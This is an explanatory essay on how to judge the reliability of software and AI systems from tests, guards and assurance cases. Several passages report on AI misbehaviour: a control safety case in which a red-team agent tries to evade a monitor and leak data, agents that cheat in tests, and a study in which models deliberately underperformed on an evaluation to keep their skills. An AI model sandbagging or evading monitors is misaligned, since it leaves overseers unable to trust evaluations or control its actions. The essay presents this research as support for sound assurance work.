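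Another option is to count something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes, since seat belts and airbags will still prevent most crashes from killing anyone. About a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Kalra and Paddock agree that a few million miles could establish the rates of crashes and injuries. But the million miles have to be free of crashes, and Google's test cars had 11 crashes, mostly minor, in their first 1.3 million miles. The argument also assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's, which is hard to check without counting deaths.

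### Adding confidence from before the test

Aircraft get certified and are very safe because regulators don't rely on testing alone. Engineers also have reasons to believe that the software contains no dangerous faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how to combine that belief with test results.

Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a system has no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. If they are right, it will pass every test. If they are wrong, it fails each test with some unknown probability *q*. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system passes *n* tests in a row, which is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Its chance of passing those tests and another 10*n* is then *x*¹¹. Once the system has passed *n* tests, the chance that it will pass 10*n* more is

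(0.95 + 0.05*x*¹¹) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05*x*)

Nobody knows *x*, so a cautious assessor tries every value and uses the worst result.

| Chance that a faulty system passes the first *n* tests (*x*) | Chance that the system passes 10*n* more |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.5% |
| 0.90 | 97.1% |
| 0.78 | 96.4% |
| 0.50 | 97.4% |
| 0.10 | 99.5% |

The worst case is a fault that causes about one failure in every 4*n* tests. It has a 78% chance of escaping the first *n* tests and a more than 90% chance of appearing in the next 10*n*. A more frequent fault would probably have shown up already, and a much rarer one may not show up later. The chance of passing the next 10*n* tests without a failure is at least 96% here, compared with one in eleven under a flat prior.

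This method is called conservative Bayesian inference. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) sets out its general form, in which the assessor considers every prior that fits the available evidence, updates each one with the test results and reports the worst answer.

Nearly all of the 96% comes from the engineers' prior confidence. A system that is 95% likely to be free of faults has at least a 95% chance of never failing, even if nobody tests it. Testing mainly limits how likely the system is to fail if it does have faults. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of an aircraft with a 10% chance of containing a fault that makes 1% of flights fail. Nobody would accept that risk, but a few hundred flights without a failure would make such a fault unlikely. If the engineers were only 50% confident that the system had no faults,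 the worst-case chance of passing 10*n* more tests without a failure would be about 60%.

### Where the confidence comes from

Confidence in aircraft software comes from knowing what a program should do and how it does it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers list the ways a system could cause harm, write requirements that prevent them, turn these into a detailed specification, and check the code against it with reviews, automatic analysis and tests. The checks are slow and expensive but fairly elementary. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident that resulted from a failure in them.

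They attribute the accidents to faulty requirements instead. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, nobody had dealt properly with the danger of a single faulty sensor. So the record justifies high confidence that aircraft software meets its specification, but less confidence that the specification is safe.

The 95% figure is a judgement, and a hard one to check. Strigini and Povyakalo observe that people estimate probabilities well when they get frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts in critical software see few products and rarely learn how often each one fails. Strigini and Povyakalo give this as their reason for not asking experts for a complete prior, but it also casts doubt on the one number they still need. A good track record builds confidence slowly. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts out ignorant and then sees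 *k* successful products in a row should give the next one a (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) chance of success, so it takes 18 successes to reach 95%.

Aviation guidance avoids giving a failure probability for software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that the available methods for predicting software reliability did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that regulators were demanding a very low failure probability and then certifying software by methods that could not demonstrate it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they report that some practitioners they respect still regard probabilities for design faults as an invitation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of engineering practices to another must think it leads to fewer accidents, which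 is already a claim about probability. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't make the probability easier to estimate.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can have this kind of confidence in a system that learned its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights until the system does well on the examples, and its developers hope it will do equally well on similar cases. Nobody understands the resulting system well enough to show that it will behave properly in all circumstances. Assessors can test it from outside, with random cases or deliberate attempts to make it fail, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this gives "very low confidence". They prefer to surround such a component with simpler guards that engineers can verify.

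The X-ray program got 20 images wrong, so the probability that it never misreads an image is zero, and conservative inference needs that probability to be above zero. The method could still support a narrower claim, such as that the program never attaches a result to the wrong patient, but ordinary code around the learned model would probably ensure that.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) apply conservative inference to self-driving cars and object that earlier mileage estimates ignored what engineers know before road testing begins. Their method can reduce the miles needed if the design justifies strong expectations of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby would deny that the design justifies such expectations for the part of the car that learned to recognise pedestrians.

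### Conditions that benchmarks rarely meet

All these calculations assume that testers draw cases at random from the operational profile, so that each situation turns up as often as it will in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If a clinic sends patients with pacemakers elsewhere, a million error-free readings from that clinic are no evidence about how the program handles pacemakers. Attackers cause a further difficulty because they look for inputs that make the system fail, however rare those inputs are.

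The calculations also assume that every result is judged correctly. Missing one failure in ten at random matters little, since 3 million clean tests would still support a claimed failure rate of about 1.1 in a million. But if the checker always misses a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it. METR found this weakness in automatic tests of AI-written code when maintainers rejected about half the code that had passed. A checker can also report failures that did not happen. If it does so for one in 10,000 correct results, 3 million tests will produce about 300 false alarms for somebody to investigate.

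Independent tests are harder to produce than they seem. A model that answers one wording of a question correctly will probably answer most other wordings correctly, so a thousand rewordings do not count as a thousand independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between results can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that under some prior beliefs, further successes eventually reduce a cautious assessor's confidence. This can happen because a system whose failures come in clusters would also produce a long run of successes if the tests had not yet reached a cluster.

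Finally, for test results to remain valid, the system and its surroundings have to stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that the only way they know to gain confidence in the repaired version is to run it for a long time. Tests that found no failures in one version of a language model are therefore weak evidence about a later version. Even if the model doesn't change, its users may start to trust it with harder questions.

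### Stress tests and simulation

Engineers often test a bridge with a heavier load than it will ever carry, since a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20. The same reasoning doesn't work for software, because nobody knows how to rank all of a program's inputs from easy to hard. A program may read a blurred X-ray correctly and fail on a clear one. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regard stress testing as mainly a way to find bugs. It is very useful for that, but passing a stress test does not establish a failure rate.

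Faster testing helps for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate how long testing would take if each case ran in a tenth of a second. A flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second would still need 1.14 million years of testing. A system that handles one case an hour would need 32 years, and one that handles one case a month would need 16 days.

Simulation can save much more by concentrating on rare events. Suppose a child runs in front of a car on one trip in 100,000, and the claim is that the car hits a child in this way on no more than one trip in 100 million. Random driving would take 300 million trips without such an accident to support that. A simulator can present the emergency every time. If the car avoids the child in 3,000 simulated cases, it fails in at most about one emergency in 1,000, and

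1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,000

The saving depends on knowing how often children run out, on the simulated children behaving like real ones, and on someone having thought of the emergency. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included the accident in which another car threw a pedestrian under a Cruise taxi. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheaper computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The main doubts were now about whether the simulated environment and the method for judging success were trustworthy. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

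### Starting with limited use

A new type of aircraft builds up its billion flight hours gradually. In the first year, the whole fleet might fly 100,000 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that, with 95% prior confidence, 10,000 failure-free hours of testing are enough to justify that first year. The first year's record then justifies a larger fleet in the second year, and so on, a process they call bootstrapping.

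Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and growing experience but, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, accepts it where there is justified prior confidence. The arithmetic supports him. Under a flat prior, a system with 10,000 clean hours has a one in 100,000 chance of reaching a billion hours without a failure. Bootstrapping in small steps does not improve this, because the chances for each step multiply to the same figure. With 95% prior confidence, the chance is at least 95%. Without that confidence, a failure before a billion hours is almost certain, though a cautious rollout limits how many people the first one can hurt.

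Koopman also objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this, but consider it ethical if the risk is tolerable from the start and falls with experience. This argument is easier to accept for passengers who choose to board a new aircraft than for pedestrians, who can't choose which cars drive past them.

A failure need not end the process if engineers learn from it. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for causes, and regulators can order repairs or ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. But retraining a learned system to correct one mistake can change its behaviour on cases it used to get right. A company that replaces its model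 every three months may have to restart its count of failure-free hours each time.

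## How assurance researchers say reported performance should count

Bootstrapping works only if an assessor has good reason to trust a system before it goes into service. Assurance researchers disagree about whether an AI component's test results can justify any of that trust. Some of the most sceptical researchers begin their argument with the history of AI.

### Richbourg's warning to the Pentagon

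In *Deep Learning*, Richbourg (2018) described two AI booms that ended when methods failed to work beyond their first uses, and thought a third was following the same course. He was a retired army officer who had directed an AI office at the West Point military academy before joining the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the American government on defence.

His most specific worry was about data. Expert systems had struggled when specialists could not write down what they knew, and he expected neural networks to struggle when people could not supply enough labelled examples. The armed forces often have very few; almost nobody had a photograph of a stealth aircraft before the planes entered service. He also thought that commanders would distrust advice that came without reasons.

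Neural networks could also fail in ways that people would not. In one well-known experiment, a program was 57.7% confident that a photograph showed a panda. After researchers altered the image in a way nobody could see, the program was 99.3% confident that it showed a gibbon. The method changes nearly every pixel by a tiny amount, not 0.04% of the pixel values as Richbourg says, but he was right that a program can be very confident and wrong.

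He wanted buyers to check that a problem suited the technology, and that they had enough examples, before spending money. Engineers could add simulations to catch a network's errors. He also recommended "healthy skepticism" about unproven performance claims. In *'It's Either a Panda or a Gibbon'*, a shorter version for defence readers published in War on the Rocks, he applied that skepticism to reports that two Facebook chatbots had invented an efficient language of their own. The chatbots' messages included "Balls have zero to me to me to me", and he thought a programming error was the likelier explanation.

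This advice has held up better than his doubt that neural networks could be applied outside pattern matching. Language models have since written working software and proved theorems, which count as pattern matching only if the term is so broad that it excludes nothing. They also need far fewer labelled examples, because they learn mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text. But ordinary text contains no radar images of secret aircraft, so some military uses are still short of data.

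The Pentagon's own AI staff have since gone beyond general caution and proposed a procedure. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose that developers state explicit claims about a system, support them with evidence, and keep checking them after the system enters service. They warn that a system can pass several separate reviews and still be dangerous. For example, security testers might look for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither would discover that a doctored image can make the robot move unsafely. They also want the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and expect clearer requirements to help, but they offer no evidence yet that programmes following their process are faster or safer.

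### Cummings on demonstrations

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, the engineer Missy Cummings (2021) used NASA's nine "technology readiness levels" to explain why demonstrations mislead people. She concentrated on level 6, where a prototype works in a relevant environment, and level 7, where it works in a realistic one. A driverless car that can handle a sunny, well-marked road in Arizona has reached level 6. To reach level 7, it must also handle the snow, low sun and faded lane markings that its customers will meet. Cummings put the driverless cars of the time at level 6.

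NASA designed the scale for hardware, and its definitions don't mention software. Cummings thinks this helps people overlook immature software inside mature machines. An aircraft is only as mature as its least mature essential part. Boeing had built 737s for over fifty years, but she estimates that the 737 MAX's control software was only at level 5 or 6.

Cummings also cites American government auditors, who studied weapons programmes that had claimed level 7 when they were really at level 6. In these programmes, 60% of the cost growth came after production began. She then doubts that the driverless-car industry could withstand cost growth of 60%, but the auditors' figure is the share of growth that came late, not the total growth. If a programme's cost rises from $100 million to $110 million, and $6 million of that increase comes after production begins, 60% of the growth came late but the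 total cost grew by only 10%.

More fundamentally, Cummings argued that machine learning builds a picture from details but can't use expectations to fill the gaps. In Las Vegas in 2017, a lorry reversed slowly towards a driverless shuttle. Its driver expected the shuttle to back away, as a person would, but the shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse, so they collided. Cummings concluded that AI should not operate in safety-critical systems without significant human oversight. She wanted companies and regulators to agree on tests before the public used such systems. She also warned that demanding perfection could mean losing real benefits, and saw a place for slow shuttles on protected routes.

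Part of this is out of date, as Waymo's safety record shows. Its driverless cars meet awkward situations every day on the streets of large cities, so they must be coping with many that Cummings thought out of reach. Waymo's trouble with school buses also fits her theory badly, because stopping for a bus with its sign out takes a simple rule rather than subtle judgment. Her distinction between levels 6 and 7 is still useful, because Waymo has shown only that its cars work in the cities where it operates, which get little snow.

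Cummings (2025) returned to driverless cars in a set of slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI: a reality check*, using Californian crash data from 2022 and 2023. She grouped the problems under headings such as perception, planning and unexpected actions by others. Waymo has driven most of its driverless miles since then, so the data are a poor guide to how often its cars crash now.

### Credit for the component, or none

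While Cummings asks whether a whole system is ready, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much of the argument for its safety should depend on the AI inside it. They use the term "assurance credit" for the weight that an assurance case gives to a component's own trustworthiness. At one extreme, the dependability perspective, the AI gets no credit, and simpler components have to keep the system safe whatever the AI does. At the other, the trustworthiness perspective, developers train and test the AI so carefully that the case can rely on it. They work close to the first extreme, much as engineers have long done with bought-in software of uncertain origin.

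A safety case can sometimes be made without giving any credit to an AI's reported performance. Suppose a drone with an AI pilot is safe as long as it stays over an empty test range. A conventional navigation system can track its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over if it crosses the boundary. Engineers know how to assure both systems. The case that the drone will not hit a house therefore does not depend on the AI's test scores, and it would still hold if those scores turned out to be inflated. The boundary enforces what Rushby in 1988 called minimum competency.

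Designers can sometimes make such a guard possible by changing the job. For example, an automated bus does not have to recognise cyclists if it runs on its own fenced track instead of a public street.

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls better benchmark scores welcome and necessary but insufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to examine the deployed system and its use, not just the model, and to encourage or require external monitoring and safe ways to fail in high-risk uses. They write that developers should engineer systems that use AI safely instead of trying to align models "in pursuit of Safe AI".

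Bloomfield and Rushby are less absolute about systems whose failures do only moderate harm. They accept that statistically valid testing might be enough for these systems if its assumptions hold, but add that typical AI benchmarks do not qualify. For a program that sorts job applications, testing on a large random sample of real applications might count, but a high score on a public test of reading comprehension would not.

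### A guarded car and its weak point

A driverless car is harder to guard than the drone. Suppose the main system uses AI to build a picture of the road and plan each move, and a conventional program checks every plan before the car carries it out. The check itself can be simple. A car travelling at 15 metres a second (about 34 miles an hour), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and brakes that slow it by 6 metres a second every second, needs

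15 × 0.2 + 15² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 22 metres

to stop. The guard rejects any plan that would bring the car closer than this to a pedestrian in its path. Engineers can review and test such a program as thoroughly as flight software.

But the guard relies on the AI's picture of the road to locate the pedestrian. If the AI has missed her, the guard will treat the road as clear, even if its calculations are correct. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other", a bicycle, unknown and a bicycle again, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfect guard that relied on the same software would not have had the right path to check.

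One remedy is to give the guard its own cameras and a separately trained AI. Suppose each of the two systems misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. But some scenes are hard for any system, such as a person in dark clothes in heavy rain. If the second system also misses just one in a hundred of the pedestrians the first one misses, both fail once in a million encounters, 100 times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby think a second system almost certainly helps, but that nobody can establish by how much, because testing independence directly would take too many cases to be feasible.

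They also borrow an example from Philip Koopman to explain why more testing may not reveal the remaining faults. One system has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000, each appearing once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, engineers will have seen practically all of the first system's faults but only about 1% of the second's, and they can try to repair only the faults they have seen. If driving is more like the second case, a good record shows that failures are rare, but not that engineers have dealt with most of their causes.

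Another remedy is an emergency brake that uses radar and no AI. Engineers can assure it, but it is crude and may brake hard for an empty cardboard box. Braking also prevents only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which emergency braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions.

They therefore propose a middle layer between the main system and the brake. It uses AI but has the simpler job of treating everything on the road as an object to avoid, without identifying it. When the main system decides that it can drive over the box, this layer changes lanes early, so the emergency brake doesn't have to act. The middle layer gets credit only for making emergency stops rare, and the claim that the car will not hit what is in front of it depends on the brake.

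This design seems the best way to use a component that usually works, because the AI's good average performance can improve comfort and convenience without anyone's life depending on it. The design still has gaps. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian had already stopped before it began to pull over, and a forward-facing brake would not have detected her underneath. Bloomfield and Rushby say an assurable guard must detect every hazard without too many false alarms, and nobody has shown how to build one for city driving.

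### The case for giving credit

Engineers can't design a guard for a use that nobody has chosen yet. The models behind chatbots might be used to summarise a contract or to suggest a drug dose, so their developers don't know which hazards matter. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty. They suggest analysing a range of representative uses, and leave much of the remaining work to the companies that build products on the models.

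In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, argue that safety cases have to change. A traditional case assumes that engineers wrote a specification, know how each part can fail, and can freeze the design once a regulator has approved it. Developers of advanced AI instead find out what a model can do by testing it after training. The supplier may then update it without telling the organisation that wrote the safety case. Tests of the model are therefore indispensable evidence, even if they are imperfect.

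Lee and colleagues offer templates for such cases. One pattern covers tasks with no agreed right answer, where the developer argues that the AI is no riskier than what it replaces. Their case study is a program that evaluates bids for government contracts, and a natural comparison would be with the officials who score bids now. But Lee and colleagues say that baselines of this kind were never certified either. The comparison could also hide a new problem, because a program might favour the same company every time, while officials' mistakes may favour different companies on different days. Another pattern requires developers to keep the case current as the model changes. This is more realistic than a case that expires without anyone noticing, but people could end up routinely adjusting the argument to fit the new results.

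*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) tries to combine guards with model tests. Its hypothetical example is an AI agent inside a technology company, and the claim is that the agent will not leak confidential data. Software monitors the agent, and a separate team tests this monitoring by building a version of the agent that tries to steal the data and get past the monitor. The developers then estimate how often a real agent would succeed if it tried equally hard. The argument fails if the team was less skilful than the model, or if the monitor works less well in practice than in the test.

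Their approach exposes a weakness in the advice to stop trying to align models. A barrier that protects well enough against accidents may not protect against an agent that looks for a way around it. Gray Swan's tests showed that some agents cheat far more often than others, so even an engineer who doesn't rely on an agent's competence has good reason to care which agent is behind the barrier.

A strict standard for crediting reported performance can also lead to deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that driverless cars ten times safer than people would be "nowhere near good enough". Germany had about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he thought that 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Yet if such cars replaced all human drivers tomorrow, 2,880 fewer people would die each year. This does not prove that regulators should approve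 every system that beats the average driver, because the cars could not replace everyone that quickly, and a bad early accident might turn the public against a technology that would have saved more people later.

### How much a test result is worth

A way to compare test results is to find out how well each distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend this for every item of evidence in an assurance case. One measure they describe is

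(*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *b* is its probability if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose a company claims its chatbot gives patients safe advice, and cites the chatbot's pass on a medical licensing exam as evidence. A safe chatbot would almost certainly pass, so *a* might be 0.99. But most unsafe chatbots would pass too, because nearly all current models do well on these exams, so *b* might be 0.9. The pass would then score 0.05. A trial testing whether patients make good decisions with the chatbot might have an 80% chance of succeeding if the chatbot is safe and a 10% chance if it is not, so a success would score 0.78.

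These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend assigning exact ones. They think the exercise is worth doing with "high" and "low", because it makes people consider how they could have got the same result if the claim were false. It also separates what someone measured from what they want to claim. They expect an assurance case to use an established theory to justify the step from measurement to claim. The 2018 headlines about machines that read better than people didn't justify that step.

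This is a better guide than giving AI either full credit or none. The same benchmark could be good evidence that one chatbot knows more medicine than another, but almost no evidence that patients should use either.

### Answers that anyone can check

Readers can check some answers without trusting the system that produced them. In 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939, in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that move the points in a space. Their Jacobian determinant, which anyone can calculate from the formulas, measures how much they stretch space around each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomials can reverse the move.

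For example, the map from (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has a determinant of 1 everywhere, and the map from (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*) reverses it. To check a counterexample, a mathematician calculates the determinant and confirms that the formulas send two different points to the same place, so nothing can reverse them. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this one was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The model's score on any benchmark doesn't affect whether the counterexample is right. The model could have given a thousand wrong answers first, and they would have used only some computer time and patience.

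Bloomfield and Rushby see similar opportunities in schedules, engineering designs and some software. An AI proposes a design and a conventional tool checks it. If the design fails, the AI tries again using the tool's error report. The design's origin doesn't matter as long as the tool is reliable and can handle that design. They give the example of an aircraft with different left and right sides, which a simulator built for ordinary aircraft might not be able to handle. People also have to tell the tool what to check. A timetable can satisfy every rule a hospital wrote down and still leave a ward without a doctor at night if nobody wrote a rule against it.

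Most work has no such check. When a program marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray, the radiologist can check it in a few seconds. If the program reports that the image is clear, the radiologist can confirm this only by reading the whole image, which is the work the program was supposed to save. So checking protects patients from false alarms much better than from missed cancers. Patients can't check medical advice either, because they lack the knowledge they are asking for. Software can be partly checked, since automatic tests catch some faults and miss others.

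A human reviewer is often the only check available, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely. If a company's safety case depends on nurses catching the AI's mistakes, the company needs evidence that nurses catch them while looking after forty other patients.

### When a low score is the good news

A high score can make a system look better than it is, but developers of the most advanced models also use low scores to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Lee and colleagues describe a safety-case template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The evidence comes mainly from tests on which the model does badly.

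For such a claim the error to fear is underestimation, and the same flaw in a test can have opposite consequences:

| Flaw in the test | Effect on the score | Claim that the model is good enough to use | Claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has seen the answers | Too high | Looks too strong | Looks too weak |
| The developer reports only the best of many runs | Too high | Looks too strong | Looks too weak |
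| Some tasks are impossible to pass | Too low | Looks too weak | Looks too strong |
| The model has poor tools or little time | Too low | Looks too weak | Looks too strong |
| The model underperforms on purpose | Too low | Looks too weak | Looks too strong |

Subtracting ten points from every reported score would protect a hospital that relies on a model's performance, but it would make a dangerous model look safer if the score measured a harmful capability. Assessors need to know what a score will be used to support before they can decide whether to adjust it up or down.

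The number of attempts can matter a great deal. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a certain computer each time it tries. A tester who gives it one attempt will probably record a failure, but a criminal who runs it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success, because 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13. The chance of success over many attempts is the relevant figure if an attacker loses almost nothing by failing, whereas for a surgeon's assistant it would be the chance of success on a single attempt.

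How much a test result should count also depends on the testers' skill. Suppose a model fails all 20 tasks in a hacking test. If it can't hack, that result is certain. If it can, but the testers gave it clumsy instructions and no tools, it might still have a 60% chance of failing them all. By Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, the 20 failures then have a weight of only 0.25 as evidence that the model can't hack. If experts had spent weeks trying to make the model succeed, a capable model might have only a 5% chance of failing every task, and the same failures would have a weight of 0.90. The score is zero in both cases, so readers need a description of the testers' effort to judge how much it means.

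Models may deliberately underperform on tests. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test and a document stating that a high score would lead developers to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others, then did worse than it could have. The researchers designed the experiment to find out whether this could happen, so it provides little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary tests, but evaluators can no longer assume that a model is always doing its best.

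Evidence that a model can't do something also goes out of date quickly. Forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated how soon models would solve competition mathematics, and a model that fails at a task may succeed when somebody gives it better tools. A responsible assurance case would include a date or an event, such as a new version or tool, after which the developer has to repeat the tests.

To test for the gravest dangers, developers mostly rely on red teams, people who try to provoke harmful behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this far too weak for risks that some describe as threats to human existence. They have a point, because a few weeks of attempts can't support a claim that anything is nearly impossible. But many of their remedies depend on knowing what a model can do. A government deciding how tightly to control the ingredients of a biological weapon would want to know whether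 widely available models can help an amateur make one, and tests are the most direct way to find out.

### What the rules ask for

Regulators mostly require companies to disclose performance, and seldom set a number that a system must reach. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Their makers must declare that accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The rules for medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. A hospital can hold the maker to a declared figure. But even if the instructions for the invented X-ray program truthfully declared 95% accuracy, the hospital would still have to find out whether its own patients resembled those in the test.

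NIST's voluntary draft guidance of January 2026 on benchmark tests of language models advises evaluators to decide what to measure before they choose a benchmark, to document how they ran it, and to qualify the conclusions they report. A companion report covers the statistics. Evaluators who followed both would largely establish whether a score is sound, but they would learn much less about how often a deployed system fails badly.

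Medical journals have gone further on reporting how systems are used in practice. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for reporting clinical trials of AI, requires authors to name the version they tested and describe how they handled poor-quality inputs and how staff used the output. It also requires an analysis of the system's errors, or an explanation of why there isn't one. Google's eye screening in Thailand shows why the handling of poor images matters. However, the guideline doesn't require anyone to run a trial, and many products reach hospitals without one.

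American authorities have acted against companies over performance claims they had already advertised. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Workado to stop making unsupported claims about a tool for detecting AI-written text, which it had advertised as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had built the model to classify academic writing, and independent tests found it 53% accurate on general writing, little better than tossing a coin. The advertised figure did not hold for customers because they used the tool on a different kind of text.

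Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a program that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In 2024 the company denied wrongdoing but agreed to a settlement that required it to disclose how it calculated such figures. To support the rate by testing alone, it would have needed about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with no severe errors, and a dependable way to check each one. Buyers can do this calculation before signing a contract.

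### One claim taken through the four questions

Suppose a company sells a program that checks each hospital prescription against the patient's records and warns staff about dangerous ones. The company advertises that the program "catches 97% of dangerous prescriptions, as many as senior pharmacists". The evidence is a test on 1,000 old prescriptions, in which the program caught 194 of the 200 dangerous ones.

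To check whether the score is sound, an outside body could collect new prescriptions, written after the company finished the program, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Several pharmacists would independently judge which prescriptions were dangerous, and the company would submit one version of the program, once. If the program caught 92% of the dangerous ones, it would get credit for 92%, with a margin of error, and not for the original 97%, even if the company had measured that figure honestly.

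**Is the comparison with people fair?** The program should be compared with pharmacists who do this work now, using the same records and taking their usual time. The comparison must also include false alarms. If the program warns about one prescription in five and pharmacists query one in 50, a hospital with 5,000 prescriptions a day would get 1,000 warnings instead of 100 queries, and staff would soon stop reading them. The program should count as matching pharmacists only if it catches nearly as many dangerous prescriptions with a similar number of warnings. The company should decide before the test how small a gap counts as "nearly", and a test with only 200 dangerous prescriptions is probably too small to show that the gap is that small.

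To test whether the program's reported performance carries over to real work, the hospital could first run it for a few months without showing anyone its warnings, and compare them with what pharmacists did. It could then switch the program on in one ward after another, in random order, and count both ignored warnings and injuries from medicines. Fewer injuries would be real evidence that the program helps, though only for that version and for similar hospitals. After an update, the hospital would repeat at least the first stage.

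**How rare are bad failures?** Suppose doctors write a tenfold overdose in one of every 10,000 prescriptions, and the hospital wants such overdoses to get past the checks no more than once in a million prescriptions. The checks can then miss at most one overdose in 100. An ordinary program that compares each dose with the maximum for the patient's weight could do this, and a test in which it caught all of about 300 randomly chosen real overdoses would support the claim. The hospital would then not need to count the AI's performance toward the target.

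This guard relies on the patient's weight, so it has the same weak point as the one in the car. If the AI extracts the weight from a doctor's notes and reads 8 kilograms as 80, the guard will approve ten times the safe dose for a baby. The weight should therefore come from the scales or a nurse's entry, and staff should check that too.

A simple table can't cover dangers that depend on a patient's whole history, such as a drug that is safe for most people but not after a particular operation. For these dangers the hospital has to rely partly on the AI, and a good trial might justify claiming that the AI misses no more than a few in a hundred. Pharmacists would still need to review prescriptions where a single miss could kill the patient.
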